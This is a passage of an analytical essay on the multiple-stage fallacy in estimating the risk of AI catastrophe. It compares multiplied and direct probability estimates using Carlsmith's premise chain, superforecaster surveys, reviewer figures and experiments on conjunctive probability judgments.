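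### Decomposing survival

Soares proposed exposing the effect of the framing by building a chain for survival too. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares chose these numbers, which he did not endorse, to show that cautious estimates at each stage can make the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

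Carlsmith's appendix had also restated the argument in terms of things going well, but that version could not serve this purpose. It divides the good outcome into the points where the chain to catastrophe could break, at the first premise, the second, and so on. Because it uses the same chain of premises as the original, consistent answers must give about 95% for safety.

In reply to Soares, Carlsmith questioned whether survival needs all three conditions. For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If it had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the overall chance of survival would be 22.5% plus 30% of the remaining 77.5%, or about 46%. So Soares's chain can also be criticized for ignoring alternative routes, in this case routes to safety.

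In a review of Carlsmith's work, the forecaster Eli Lifland made a related proposal, which was to ask how humanity could reach a state in which no actor deploys AI systems that disempower people. A forecaster who thinks about one dangerous system at a time may forget how many developers have to avoid deploying one. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

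Carlsmith's general answer was that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain. It makes sense to break up a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. When one hidden factor drives several stages, as Trump's skill as a campaigner may have done, the forecaster should make that factor a separate premise. This is sensible, but the forecaster has to spot the hidden factor first.

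### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog

The same argument has returned over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, named five ways in which humanity could escape catastrophe from misaligned AI. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, sets them out in a rebuttal:

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
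|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training on human feedback makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chances of failure multiply to 2.6%. Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He said he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones, and that his case differed from Silver's because passing the first stages would not make the rest nearly certain.

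Harms accuses Bulldog of all three errors. Bulldog had written that an "outside view" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps, and Harms replies that modest guesses of this kind can produce any answer. For example, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

If the charge of middling probabilities means that estimates drift toward 50%, it does not explain Bulldog's low total. Three of the five chances of failure are below one half, and such a drift would have raised them. Correcting all five for recall errors, with d at 0.1, lowers the total to about 2.1%.

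Harms's case is stronger on alternative routes. Several dangers fall outside the five stages, including a single rogue system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence. Bulldog did count deliberate misuse, but he estimated it separately at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment.

Conditioning matters most at the third stage, which applies only if ordinary training has already failed. That failure would suggest that alignment is hard. If that evidence lowered the chance that better methods work from 70% to 30%, the total risk estimate would rise from 2.6% to 6%. Bulldog could answer that researchers who had seen the first method fail would work harder on the next. Neither support theory nor the product rule can settle this disagreement about what the failure would reveal.

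## What happens when multiplied and direct estimates are compared

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected judgments of Carlsmith's six premises from 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, supported the work with a $231,000 contract. The 21 first worked alone, then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform. A last round of revisions ended in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

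| Question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
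| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated probability of the whole | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the last column, the superforecasters' median for the whole is about five times the product of their medians for the stages, which looks like a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy. But in the first round the product was three times the stated figure, which a bias that always lowers products would not produce.

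### Medians do not multiply

Much of the gap between multiplied and direct estimates can come from taking medians. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two stages. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. Their own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and these medians multiply to only 4%. The two results differ even though no forecaster has made an error. The product of the medians can also be the higher figure. If the three give 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%, the medians multiply to 25% while the median product is 9%.

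The fair comparison is between the product of each forecaster's probabilities and the same forecaster's direct estimate of the total. Carlsmith's post includes the individual figures from the first round, in which 17 of the 21 superforecasters gave six usable probabilities and a single number for the total. Of the other four, one skipped a premise, one wrote "less than 1%", one answered "20% or around 0%", and one gave two sets of forecasts, which Carlsmith averaged. For 13 of the 17, the total matches the product, allowing for rounding. The median product for the 17 is 0.23%, barely below the median total of 0.3%.

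Four superforecasters gave totals that differed from the product of their premise estimates. For two of them the difference was mild, with totals of 5% against a product of 2.8% and 12% against 16%. The other two gave 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%. In both of these cases, the total is the same number the forecaster had given for disempowerment, the fifth premise. They may have read that question as asking for the overall chance of disempowerment instead of the chance given the earlier premises. If so, the two largest gaps result from a misunderstanding of the survey.

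In the last part of its survey, Good Judgment described the fallacy and asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the whole directly, and in which direction. The question was a good one, but it came too late in the survey. Respondents had already worked through six premises, so they knew roughly what the product was when they made the "direct" estimate.

The superforecasters also answered a supplementary question, which allows a third estimate. They gave a median probability of 6% that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause humanity to go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200. Multiplying this by their median of 40% for AGI by 2070 gives about 2.4%, which is therefore also a product of medians. That is more than ten times the 0.2%, but the question allows another 130 years and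 covers any route to losing control. It also uses a different threshold for the technology, as suggested by the gap between their 40% for AGI and 80% for Carlsmith's systems.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Before the superforecasters reviewed the report, Carlsmith had asked researchers and academics to review it. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* tabulates their probabilities. The last column gives the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070, "not necessarily calculated from previous premises". Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise.

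| Reviewer | Product of the six figures | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

Eight of the nine totals match the product closely. The reviewers probably either multiplied the stages and wrote down the answer, or adjusted the stages until they reached a total they already believed. In both cases the total isn't an independent check on the product, so the match isn't evidence that multiplied and direct estimates agree.

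The table is more informative about Soares's worry that modest guesses push any six-stage estimate toward 1.6%. The products range from 0.00002% to 44%, so the six-stage format still allowed very different estimates, though it may have lowered each one somewhat.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception, and his listed objections include worries about the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares shared those worries. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he multiplied three stages of his own, at 85%, 95% and 95%, to get 77%, then said the result seemed a bit low. He attributed this partly to the fallacy and partly to catastrophes that did not quite fit his three stages. So the people who overrode their multiplied estimates already distrusted multiplication and already thought catastrophe likely. They may have been correcting a real bias, but the numbers would look the same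 if they were defending a prior conviction.

### Estimates with known answers

None of this shows which kind of estimate is more accurate, because that requires knowing the right answer. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 29 students in Basel saw samples of marbles from five boxes, each with its own proportion of solid and striped marbles. The students then estimated the chance of single draws, such as a solid marble from the red box, and of combined draws, such as a solid marble from the red box and a striped one from the blue box. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

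The students' estimates were on average 3 to 4 points too high for a single box and 17 to 18 points too high for two boxes. More experience with the boxes made the students better at ranking the combinations but did not reduce the overestimates.

Multiplying would have helped a great deal. The students judged 20 of the 40 possible combinations of marbles from two different boxes. Multiplying their average single-box estimates for all 40 gives results that are only about 2 points too high on average, though individual results err in both directions. In two of the boxes, 95% of the marbles were solid, and the students' average estimates for them were 83% and 82%. These multiply to 68%, but the true chance of drawing two solid marbles was 90%. Critics of multiplied estimates have this kind of error in mind, and it appears when every stage is very likely.

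Nilsson and colleagues think most of the students were averaging the two probabilities, with extra weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower, 50% and 80% combine to 56%, while multiplying them gives the right answer, 40%. In a second experiment, memory aids for the single-box probabilities reduced the overestimation.

This matters for the Good Judgment survey, which asked for a direct estimate of catastrophe in worlds where all six premises hold. Someone who averages probabilities instead of multiplying them will give too high an estimate, so a direct estimate above the product doesn't prove that the product is too low. The marble problem was much easier than estimating AI risk, though, because the draws were independent and nobody had to imagine how the first would change the second.

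Another form of decomposition has also done well against direct judgment. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, studied a method that splits the question by a related event. To estimate A, a person judges how likely B is, how likely A is if B happens, and how likely A is if B does not happen. The estimate is then

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

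In two experiments, Kleinmuntz and colleagues found multiplied estimates more reliable and more accurate than direct ones. They attribute this to the arithmetic, which cancels some random error and makes overly extreme answers less common.

Suppose B has a probability of 50%, A has a probability of 60% if B happens and 40% if it does not, and each of these three judgments has an independent random error of typically 10 percentage points. The errors partly cancel when the judgments are combined, so the resulting estimate of A's probability has a typical error of about 7.5 points. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression of this kind, in which the benefit of decomposition depends on the characteristics of the component judgments.

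A chain like Carlsmith's has only half of this structure, because it keeps the branch where each premise holds and counts the other branch as zero, so there is nothing to average. If each of six stage estimates is typically off by a fifth of its value, the product is typically off by about half. The product could still be more accurate than a direct guess about something this unfamiliar, but the 1996 result doesn't show that it is.

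### Percentages and odds

Direct estimates can be far less stable than anything in the Good Judgment data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters judged threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

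In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first listed ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians are 750,000 times smaller than 5% and 600,000 times smaller than 2%, respectively, and both differences are far larger than a fivefold gap between a product and a direct estimate.

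Both the format and the examples changed between the surveys, so the format alone may not explain the difference in results. In a discussion of the results, one commenter suggested separating the two effects by giving the rare examples as percentages and common events as odds. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all extinction in percentages and half of it in odds, so the relative size of the AI risk stayed roughly the same even though both medians changed.

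The contradiction shows that the two answers can't both be right, but not which is more accurate. Percentages may make 1% feel like the smallest respectable answer, or a list that includes death by lightning may lead people to give tiny numbers. Researchers could ask about rare events with known frequencies in both formats and score the answers. That would at least show which format works better for rare events in general.

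The tournament's own participants may have been less susceptible. An employee of the institute expected this because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If answering in odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 100, their median for extinction would have been 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%.

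Multiplied estimates may be somewhat protected here, because most stage probabilities fall between 5% and 95%, a range in which people have practice using percentages. The protection is incomplete because some stages fall outside that range. Thorstad's total, for example, is so low mainly because two of its stages are set at 0.1% and 0.5%.

### From short-range questions to a single catastrophe

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by mid-2025. These questions covered subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Their record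 on short-range questions therefore offers little help in choosing between their median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run. If people disagree mostly about long-run questions, which nobody can score yet, scoring their short-run forecasts will not show who is wrong.

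*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, describes a thought experiment with two forecasters. One always knows and states the true probability. The other does the same, but states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first outscores the second. The essay concludes that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice.

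The thought experiment makes the two forecasters a little too hard to tell apart, because only 1% of its events are rare enough for them to disagree. Suppose instead that every event has a true chance of 0.2%, and one forecaster says 0.2% while the other says 1%, as in the two Good Judgment figures. Several hundred events would then usually be enough to tell them apart. But AI catastrophe is a single event, and if it is an extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

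The scored studies therefore apply to AI risk only in a limited way. People seem to overestimate "A and B" because of how they combine numbers, and there's no obvious reason they would stop doing so when the subject is AI, though the size of the error could be quite different. Drawing marbles from a box involves nothing like the harder task of judging what the world would look like after several unprecedented events. Even *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes better ways to elicit such forecasts, acknowledges that the gains might be modest and limited to a horizon of one to five years.

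### Checks on a multiplied estimate

Forecasters can most easily check how much their answer depends on the method by writing down a direct estimate before they see any stages, using the same event, deadline and format for both estimates. Good Judgment could have done this by moving one question to the front of its survey. With several forecasters, analysts should calculate each person's product before taking the median.

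A stronger test would randomly assign people to three groups. One gives only a direct estimate, another judges six stages, and the third judges the same chain merged into three stages. If fewer stages reliably produce a higher total, the format is affecting the answer. The groups would have to be large, since the 21 superforecasters working alone gave totals from zero to 15%. Asking the same people again some weeks later would require fewer people, but they might remember their first answer.

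Another group could work through a survival chain like the one Soares proposed. If multiplying the stages gives one group a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other a 20% chance of survival, 75% of the probability is unaccounted for. Some of it would belong to routes that neither chain covers, and some would come from stage estimates that were too low. Part of the shortfall might also reflect differences between the groups, which is another reason to make them large.

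A forecaster can fairly easily add back the routes to catastrophe that a chain of premises leaves out by asking how likely catastrophe would be if at least one premise failed. Conditioned assessment already includes this branch. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe in those worlds, since the chance that at least one premise fails is about 95%. In his review, Lifland estimated the two separately, giving 30% for Carlsmith's chain and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

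When a gap remains, the forecaster should trace it to particular numbers. Kokotajlo gave the first premise 77%, so if all of his 65% comes from Carlsmith's chain, the other five premises must multiply to 84%, but his figures for them multiply to 57%. He could raise some of those figures, count catastrophes outside the chain, or lower the 65%, and each choice is a claim about AI that others can dispute.
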